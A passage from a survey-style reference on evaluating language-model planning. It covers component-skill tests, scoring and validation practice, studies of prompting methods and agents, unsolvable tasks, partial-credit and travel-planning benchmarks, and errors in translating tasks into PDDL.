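This result may not apply to larger models. The researchers tested one small model on two unseen domains, and they present its zero success rate as strong evidence only for that setting. Some of their other results were erratic. When they removed the timestamps and brackets from the training plans, which were otherwise identical, the success rate in Blocksworld fell from 90% to 4%. A domain with rovers is also hard for much better models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of the benchmark's 45 Rovers tasks with ordinary names. But it still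 solved 15 without those names and without recognising the domain, where the small model would have had to start from nothing.

### Tests of component skills

Researchers can test the separate skills that planning seems to need instead of asking for a whole plan. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) has open-ended questions on eight such skills in 13 domains, and programs to check the answers. The last column of the table uses a division from a later study of the same questions.

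| Skill | What the model has to give | Ability it mainly draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | every action allowed in the current state | operational |
| Progression | the facts that an action makes true and false | operational |
| Validation | the first illegal action in a plan | operational |
| Next action | an action that brings the goal closer | some of both |
| Reachability | a fact that can never become true | enumeration |
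| Action reachability | an action that can never become allowed | enumeration |
| Landmarks | a fact that every valid plan must make true | enumeration |
| Justification | the same plan without one or two needless actions | little of either |

The best reasoning model in the test, o1-preview, scored 89% on progression and 80% on next action, but 66% or less on the other six tasks. All the models did badly on applicability, reachability, action reachability and landmarks.

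o1-preview did better at choosing an action that shortens the remaining path than at listing the allowed actions, which is odd for a planner. To list the allowed actions, a program only has to check their preconditions, while choosing an action that shortens the path is as hard as finding a shortest plan. A search program couldn't do better on the harder problem, because it has to identify the allowed actions before it can compare them. The pattern is consistent with a model that is good at predicting what usually comes next.

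But the scoring partly explains the low applicability scores. An answer counts as correct only if it lists every allowed action and no others. If errors are independent, a model that gets each of eight actions right 95% of the time would list all eight only 66% of the time. A planner needs only one suitable action at each step, so a model can score low on this skill and still write valid plans.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used these questions to find out whether planning is one ability or several. They tested eleven open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters, and fitted statistical models of the kind that exam designers use. In the version that fitted best, the chance of a correct answer is

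P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each, and σ turns each difference into a probability. Because the probabilities multiply, one ability can't make up for the other. If they are 90% and 10%, the model answers correctly 9% of the time, and perfecting the stronger ability would raise that only to 10%.

The researchers call the first ability operational reasoning, which is knowing which actions are allowed now and what they change. The second is structural enumeration, which is working out what can and can't happen over many steps. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but hardly changed the second. The small model that followed the rules of Rover and Briefcase but wandered shows much the same split.

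In a further experiment, Qwen3.5-27B answered 57% of the reachability questions correctly on its own, and 70% when the researchers gave it a complete list of what could be reached. It scored only 35% when it had to write a program to produce that list, mostly because the program described the task wrongly or searched it incorrectly. The final answer was right whenever the program's list was right. The difficulty again seems to be in turning a description into a working model of the task.

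Huang and colleagues' result may not hold for the strongest current models, since they tested none of the leading proprietary ones. But it fits one finding from the benchmark. In Sokoban, where a solver has to foresee when a push will make the goal unreachable, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 tasks and the best planner solved 22. In Spanner, where picking up every spanner keeps the goal reachable, Gemini solved all 45.

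### Which predictions failed

If language models solve planning problems by retrieval, hiding the names should ruin their results. This prediction held for every ordinary language model that Kambhampati's group tested, but it failed partly for o1-preview and almost completely for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 94% of its score. Sceptics can reply that Gemini retrieves methods by structure instead of by name. That is possible, but the retrieval they originally described relied on familiar text, and very little of that remains when the names are random strings. They would also have to explain why Gemini's score fell no more in the domains it didn't recognise than in those it did.

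Language models do not plan as classical planners do. Names make no difference to a classical planner, but every model that solved any tasks in the benchmark solved fewer without them, and harmful names cut R1's success rate on an easy task from 83% to 14%. The evidence better fits a weaker version of the opposing view, that the best models work from the rules but sometimes misread them.

If a model works from the rules, it should also be able to plan in a domain invented after its training, with rules unlike those of any published domain. The 1.7-billion-parameter model failed a much milder version of this test, and none of these studies gave the test itself to a frontier model.

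## How external validators should be used to judge plans

A sound validator determines whether a particular plan is valid. A success rate also depends on which tasks the researchers chose, how many attempts they allowed and which failures they counted, so it can mislead even when the validator judges every plan correctly.

Planning researchers learned much of this from decades of competitions between classical planners. In *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025) urge people who work with language models to adopt the same habits. Corrêa and colleagues followed their guidelines for the benchmark on which Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks. The 2026 conference version puts four recommendations first: specifying the planning problem, using checks that others can repeat independently, comparing with strong planners, and testing on varied, new tasks of increasing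 difficulty.

### A scoring procedure

Researchers must first decide what counts as a solution. Depending on its settings, the planner Fast Downward can look for any valid plan or for an optimal one, and proving that a plan is optimal can take most of the effort. A paper that accepts any valid plan from a language model but sets the planner to find an optimal one makes the model look better than it is. Katz and colleagues therefore ask for the planner's full settings as well as its name.

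The test tasks should be new to the model. The puzzles in a popular Game of 24 test came from a public website, so models may have seen the answers in training. Researchers can instead generate random tasks with programs that exist for more than 60 PDDL domains. But a new task may be no harder than an old one, or even the same task with the objects renamed. For example, if a model trains on Blocksworld tasks with 3 to 7 blocks and is tested on tasks with 7 to 20, the test tasks may still be much like those in training. If no plan is longer than 10 steps, no test plan moves more than five blocks, because moving a block takes two steps.

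Katz and colleagues are wary of using misleading names to counter memorisation of tasks, since the names may confuse a language model for reasons unrelated to planning. Disguised tasks do seem harder to read, as the previous section showed. Evaluations should probably report results under both ordinary and random names, and treat the result under ordinary names as the main score.

Researchers should fix the number of attempts in advance and always report the single-attempt success rate, because retries with a validator can raise a 35% success rate to 99%. They also need enough tasks to limit the uncertainty due to chance. If a solver succeeds on 68% of 360 tasks, that uncertainty is about 5 points either way. With 40 tasks, it is about 14 points.

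Empty, unreadable and refused answers count as failures. Listing them separately lets readers see how much of the failure rate comes from the answer format.

The validator should be separate from the code that solves the task. When researchers combine the two, the check may fail to test whether each action is allowed. Katz and colleagues have seen this in published work, and they cite the paper that introduced Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model explores several partial solutions. Researchers should also check that each task can be solved. *TREK*, a test of travel planning by Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), supplies a reference answer for each task that gets a perfect score from the same program that scores the models. A check like this would have exposed the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles in Apple's study.

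A comparison with classical planners shows how hard the tasks are, but the result depends heavily on which planner is used. Corrêa and colleagues ran three. LAMA, the usual choice in earlier studies of language models, solved 204 tasks, while the competition winners DecStar and Scorpion Maidu solved 227 and 234. If they had run only LAMA, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have led by 41 tasks instead of 11, and GPT-5, which solved 205, would have seemed to match classical planning. The best planner also varies by domain. DecStar solved 38 Spanner tasks, for example, and LAMA only 15. Using the best of the three in each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini did, but choosing it requires already knowing the results.

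Katz and colleagues also warn against comparing methods that offer different guarantees. A language model alone offers none, but if VAL rejects its invalid plans, the combined system returns only valid ones and can fairly be compared with a planner.

Finally, evaluations should report the computing resources used to achieve each success rate. In the same benchmark, each planner ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, whereas DeepSeek-R1 alone requires more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. Counts of tokens, calls and retries let readers judge whether a higher score is worth the extra computation.

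### A test of prompting methods and agents

In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published a study that applies most of this procedure but includes no classical planner for comparison. Developers often credit prompting methods and agent designs with abilities such as tracking constraints, correcting errors or noticing that a goal is unreachable. The evidence is usually an overall success rate or another model's judgment, and neither tests those abilities directly.

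The test covers five domains, each with eight solvable tasks and two unsolvable ones. Three domains are old: Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper, in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. The researchers created the other two: the server domain from the beginning of this reference, and a hospital domain in which patients have to be placed in suitable beds and some beds are dirty or blocked.

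The researchers chose four older, non-reasoning models because the methods under test were designed for such models. Each model tried every task once with each of six prompting methods, giving 1,200 episodes of planning in advance. Each also tried every task once under each of three agent designs, giving 600 episodes of acting step by step.

In advance planning, the model read an English description and returned either a whole plan or the verdict "unsolvable". An acting agent made one call at a time, either to inspect the world or to change it, and an illegal action ended the episode. These are the success rates on the 40 solvable tasks:

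| Method | Tokens per episode | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In advance:* plain prompt | 1,500 | 12.5% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| Reason step by step first | 4,300 | 27.5% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 62.5% |
| List subgoals first | 2,900 | 17.5% | 75.0% | 22.5% | 65.0% |
| List the constraints first | 3,000 | 20.0% | 57.5% | 20.0% | 57.5% |
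| Draft, then correct slips | 7,100 | 7.5% | 57.5% | 22.5% | 50.0% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 32,300 | 17.5% | 42.5% | 15.0% | 35.0% |
| *Acting:* reason, then act (ReAct) | 25,600 | 7.5% | 40.0% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| ReAct with notes on rejected calls | 28,700 | 7.5% | 35.0% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| ReAct with a second copy as critic | 45,100 | 0% | 35.0% | 10.0% | 32.5% |

GPT-4o scored highest both when planning in advance (77.5%) and when acting (40%). Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a plain prompt and did worse for three of the four models. Step-by-step reasoning helped three models, but no difference between methods was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With only 40 tasks, a gain in advance planning had to reach 25 percentage points to be significant, so some of the smaller gains may be real.

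The environment did not force the agents to do worse than the advance planners. An agent could have read the whole task with four calls, planned as an advance planner would, and then carried out the plan. The call limit left room for this with every advance plan that succeeded. But only 7.3% of the agents' actions followed a check of the current state, and in 58% of the episodes in which an agent acted, it never checked. This explains why agents gained nothing from being able to check the state, but not why they did worse than advance planners, which can't check it at all. The researchers suspect that the agents committed to actions before they had a complete plan.

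### What the success rate alone would have hidden

Illegal actions caused most of the failures. They occurred in 89% of the failed advance plans for solvable tasks and ended 84% of the agents' failed episodes on such tasks. Developers can therefore use a validator to block an agent's illegal actions before they are executed, as the researchers recommend. It is not known whether the agents would then recover.

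A method can also change how a model fails without changing how often it fails. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have had little effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's success rate, which went from 25% to 22.5%. But the share of its plans that were executable fell from 45% to 27.5%. With the plain prompt, more of its plans had followed the rules but missed the goal. When a critic was added to ReAct, illegal actions became only slightly less common, and the share of episodes on solvable tasks that ran out of calls rose from 0.6% to 15%.

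The researchers acknowledge that the study has only 50 tasks, with one run per setting. The worlds are fully visible and predictable, and no other agents act in them. Random object names make the three old domains less familiar but don't remove the advantage of having seen them. The study also uses adapted versions of some methods. For example, the agent with notes could learn only within an episode, while the original method learns from one attempt to the next. Ending an episode at the first illegal action suits settings where a mistake is dangerous, but it prevents agents from learning from a rejection. In a case described in the previous section, DeepSeek-R1 did much better when it saw the result of each action.

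Reasoning models may behave differently. The best models of late 2026 solve sliding puzzles reliably, so we can infer little about current systems from the success rates in the table. The advice on reporting doesn't depend on the models. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues want studies to report the types of failure and the cost along with the success rate, to state whether the system planned in advance or acted, and to include tasks that have no solution.

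### Tasks with no solution

The models recognised that no plan existed in only 32 of 360 episodes on unsolvable tasks, or 8.9%. Even this figure overstates their ability, because 13 of the 22 correct verdicts in advance planning concerned a single Gripper task. In that task, neither gripper is free and neither holds a ball, so the robot can never pick anything up. Other tasks required more foresight, such as a Logistics task in which the destination city has no truck. The models wrongly called a solvable task unsolvable in only one of 1,440 episodes.

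A test of whether a planner recognises unsolvable tasks needs to measure both how often it identifies them correctly and how often it calls a solvable task unsolvable (a false alarm), since a system that always answers "unsolvable" would identify every impossible task. False alarms made o1-preview's "unsolvable" answers on renamed Blocksworld tasks almost uninformative.

VAL can't confirm that a task is unsolvable, because it checks plans and an unsolvable task has none. For small tasks, a program can confirm this by searching every reachable state. For larger ones, some planning programs can produce a proof of unsolvability, which a separate program checks.

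A model may also call a task impossible for the wrong reason. Of the 800 trips in *TREK*, 267 are impossible because of the route, the budget or something that doesn't exist. A refusal counts as correct only if it gives the right cause. Fewer lucky refusals are therefore counted as correct, though a model that picks one of the three causes at random will still be right a third of the time.

### Plan length and the first error

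A valid plan can still be wasteful, so an evaluation needs to measure plan quality as well as the number of tasks solved. Competitions for satisficing planners use a score in which each solved task earns c\*/c points, where c is the cost of the submitted plan and c\* is the cost of the best known one. Suppose one solver finds plans for all ten tasks in a test, each at twice the best known cost, while another solves only six but matches the best known cost on each. The first solves more tasks, but the second has the higher quality score, 6 to 5.

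Because c\* is only the best known cost, scores can fall when someone finds a better plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues avoided this by computing the length of the shortest plan for every solvable task. Successful plans in their study scored 0.95 on average by that measure.

Computing the optimum is practical only for small or specially built tasks. Proving that a plan is optimal is PSPACE-complete, so in general it is as hard as planning itself. Katz and colleagues consider it meaningless to count how often a planner finds an optimal plan if it can't guarantee one. That is right for users who need the guarantee, but such counts can help researchers study how a model plans, as they did for Gemini 3 Pro's strategy in Blocksworld.

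When a plan is invalid, the most useful extra information is where it first goes wrong. Kumar and Cohen used this information to improve the prompt for DeepSeek V3, which planned on a small grid by writing out simple steps, such as listing the moves allowed from a cell. A program found the first illegal move, and sometimes the first detour before it, and the researchers added the right answer for that step to the prompt. After 60 training tasks, the success rate on new tasks rose from 33% to 89%, with no validator at test time. The corrections took up about 2,000 characters. Prompting with complete solutions to similar tasks took up ten times as much space and gave a success rate of only 9%.

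The position of the first error is less useful as a score. In Blocksworld, a solver can pick up a block and put it down again forever without breaking a rule. If researchers scored plans by the number of legal steps before the first error, this solver would score higher than one that made an illegal move when it was one step from the goal.

### Credit for part of a plan

Tasks such as staff scheduling have many requirements, and a plan may meet most but not all of them. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores for 467 such tasks. *All-pass* is the share of plans that meet every item on the task's checklist. *Avg-pass* is the average share of checklist items that a plan meets.

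| Model | All-pass | Avg-pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 63.17% | 92.35% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 58.56% | 84.60% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 58.09% | 90.03% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.25% | 88.36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.07% | 74.04% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.27% | 30.11% |

The gap between the two scores is about what we would expect if errors were independent. A model that meets each requirement 92.35% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all of them 62% of the time if there are six and 30% if there are fifteen. In the tasks with at least fifteen requirements, GPT-5.4 at its highest effort met all of them 40% of the time, somewhat more often than we would expect from independent errors.

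Avg-pass shows how close failed plans came to passing, but it would be a poor success rate. Qwen3-32B scores 30% while producing almost no usable plans. Avg-pass also weights every item equally, whether a violation is a nuisance or makes the plan impossible to carry out, and it can change the ranking. For example, GPT-5.4 at high effort is slightly ahead of medium effort on All-pass but more than five points behind on Avg-pass.

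Partial credit may also be a poor reward in training. Zhao and colleagues report that training on an early batch of about 1,000 tasks brought no clear gains and made the model worse at following general instructions. They suspect the checks were too permissive and rewarded plans that got many details right but didn't fit together. Later batches, with more clearly defined best solutions, worked better, though they say this needs more systematic experiments.

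A language model, GPT-oss-120b, judged whether each checklist item was met. Strictly speaking, both scores, including All-pass, are therefore apparent rather than validated success rates.

### Travel plans

Many everyday tasks have no formal model, so one objection to strict validation is that it suits puzzles but penalises systems that help people with loosely described problems. Katz and colleagues reply that researchers should then choose a version of the problem in which correctness is well defined. Travel planning shows how far researchers can take this approach.

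TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark, has 1,225 travel requests. For each, the solver must write a multi-day itinerary using data such as flights and hotels. *Hard constraints* come from the request, such as the budget. *Commonsense constraints* are ones most travellers would take for granted, such as not eating at the same restaurant every day. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) lists the benchmark's measures: how often the solver delivers a plan, how well it meets each kind of constraint, and the *final pass rate*, the share of plans that meet every constraint.

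In 2024, an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had a final pass rate of 0.6%, according to Qi and colleagues. They add that GPT-4 Turbo had to convert each free-form itinerary into structured data before scripts could check it, so a conversion error could change the score. Two years later, Zhao and colleagues measured 35.72% on the test set for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and 47.93% after training it on 300 of their own planning tasks. That may not be the best score to date, since systems that pass the constraints to a formal solver also do much better than the 2024 agent. The comparison over time is rough too, because the 2024 agent had to look up its own information, while the benchmark also has an easier mode that supplies everything in the prompt.

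Unlike TravelPlanner, *TREK* tests whether a plan meets needs that the traveller doesn't state. It defines 13 types of traveller, such as families with children and people with disabilities, and gives each type a fixed list of facilities it needs. A program then checks whether the places in the itinerary have them. The best of 15 agents, GPT-5.6, produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the solvable trips, and the median agent for 6.6%. GPT-5.6 met the unstated needs in 46.3% of the trips that had any, but it passed each of the other checks at least 86.7% of the time.

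A program can check these needs only because the researchers decided what each type of traveller wants, and such decisions can be wrong. An earlier version of the test listed nineteen pairs of traveller types as incompatible. An audit found thousands of places that suited both members of each pair, and several of the pairs rested on stereotypes about age or disability. The researchers dropped the list. Had they kept it, a program could have enforced it perfectly and still scored plans against wrong assumptions about what people need.

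Some preferences are easy to formalize. If a traveller wants few changes of train, a formal model can penalize each change. Other preferences depend on how the whole trip feels. *Trip+* (2026) first checks a plan against rules, then has a language model simulate the trip minute by minute as a particular traveller and score fatigue, exposure to bad weather, time pressure and similar factors. Agents often did poorly on the traveller's experience and on matching the traveller's profile, so a feasible trip was not necessarily a good one. But the simulated traveller's score is only one model's judgement. Researchers should report it beside the results of the rule checks, so that a high score can't make up for an error such as a nonexistent flight.

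### Valid plans for the wrong problem

A language model can also translate informal tasks into PDDL. A classical planner can then solve the task and VAL can check the plan, but both work from the translation. In the three-block task from the first section, A has to end up on B and B on C. If the translation leaves out the second goal, VAL will accept a plan that moves C to the table and puts A on B, although this doesn't do what the user asked.

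In *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues measured how often such errors occur in the rules of a domain. They invented 24 domains, described the facts and actions in English, and had nine models write the preconditions and effects. In the 16 easier domains, nearly all the files were readable, and most could be used to generate plans. To test whether a file had the right meaning, they generated up to 100 plans for each of two tasks from both the model's version and the true one, then used VAL to check each version's plans against the other. A domain passed only if all the plans were valid in both versions. The best model, GPT-5 mini, passed on 5 of the 16 domains. The number it got right may be even lower, because other tasks might reveal differences that these two missed.

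In the eight hardest domains, the most common fault was that the model's version of the domain allowed actions it should have ruled out, usually because a precondition was missing. A validator using such a file accepts invalid plans, which inflates the success rate, while an extra precondition makes it reject valid ones. Missing conditions are also harder for models to spot. When asked whether an action's definition contained a mistake, the nine models were right 83% of the time on questions about wrongly added facts and 70.5% of the time on those about missing facts. They also reported errors in 29% of the correct definitions.

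Rosa, Santos and colleagues, in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, a paper from a 2026 ICAPS workshop, studied the easier half of the job. GPT-4.1 mini received the rules of the domain and only had to write the task file. The system accepted a file if it was readable and fitted the domain, a planner solved it, VAL approved the plan, and a language model acting as critic found that it matched the English description. Otherwise, the model could try again twice. The researchers then compared each file with a reference version. With one solved example in the prompt, the results were:

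| Tasks | Accepted by every check | Same as the reference | Accepted but different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium, three classical domains | 58.3% | 41.7% | 20.0% |
| AutoPlanBench, the same three domains | 75.0% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| AutoPlanBench, three other domains | 48.3% | 65.0% | 1.7% |
| Tasks with durations or quantities | 73.3% | 6.7% | 66.7% |

A file can differ from the reference and still be correct, because one problem can have several correct descriptions, so the last row doesn't mean that two thirds of the tasks were mistranslated. To test the critic, the researchers themselves checked 24 files against the English descriptions. The critic had accepted 9 of the 17 files they judged faithful and 3 of the 7 they judged unfaithful, so it agreed with them in 13 of 24 cases, barely better than chance. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to rely on the critic.

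VAL did not catch these errors either. In the tasks with durations or quantities, the planner solved 75% of the files, and VAL approved plans for the same 75%. This is expected, because the planner and VAL read the same file. Running VAL after a planner can catch bugs in the planner, but it can't detect a wrong goal in the file.

Errors also occur in the other direction, when a model turns PDDL into English for a test. Katz and colleagues found one in an early version of AutoPlanBench. In a domain about watching a film, the model had translated the action "get-pop", which means fetching a soda, as "get population of an object". A language model that failed such a task would have been following rules that made no sense.

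### What a validator can certify in such cases

When someone translates a task into a formal file, a validator can certify only that the plan solves the task as the file describes it, so the translation needs a separate check. People can check a domain's rules once and reuse them for every task, but each new initial state and goal could be mistranslated.

Test plans are a practical way to check the rules. Plans that are known to work should pass, and plans with a deliberate mistake should fail. The faulty plans matter more because models often leave out preconditions, and a file that allows too much will still accept all the good plans. In the server example, the plan that powers off a busy server would show whether the file includes the rule against it.

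For individual tasks, people can check a random sample of translations against the original descriptions and report how many are wrong. This puts limits on the true success rate. If VAL accepts plans for 80% of the tasks and 10% of the translations are faulty, at most 10% of the verdicts can be wrong, so the true rate lies between 70% and 90%. These limits are less exact in practice because a sample only gives an estimate of the share of faulty translations.

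A program can verify that a travel plan uses flights in the database, leaves enough time for connections and stays within the budget at the listed prices, but it can't verify that the database is up to date or that the travellers will enjoy the trip.
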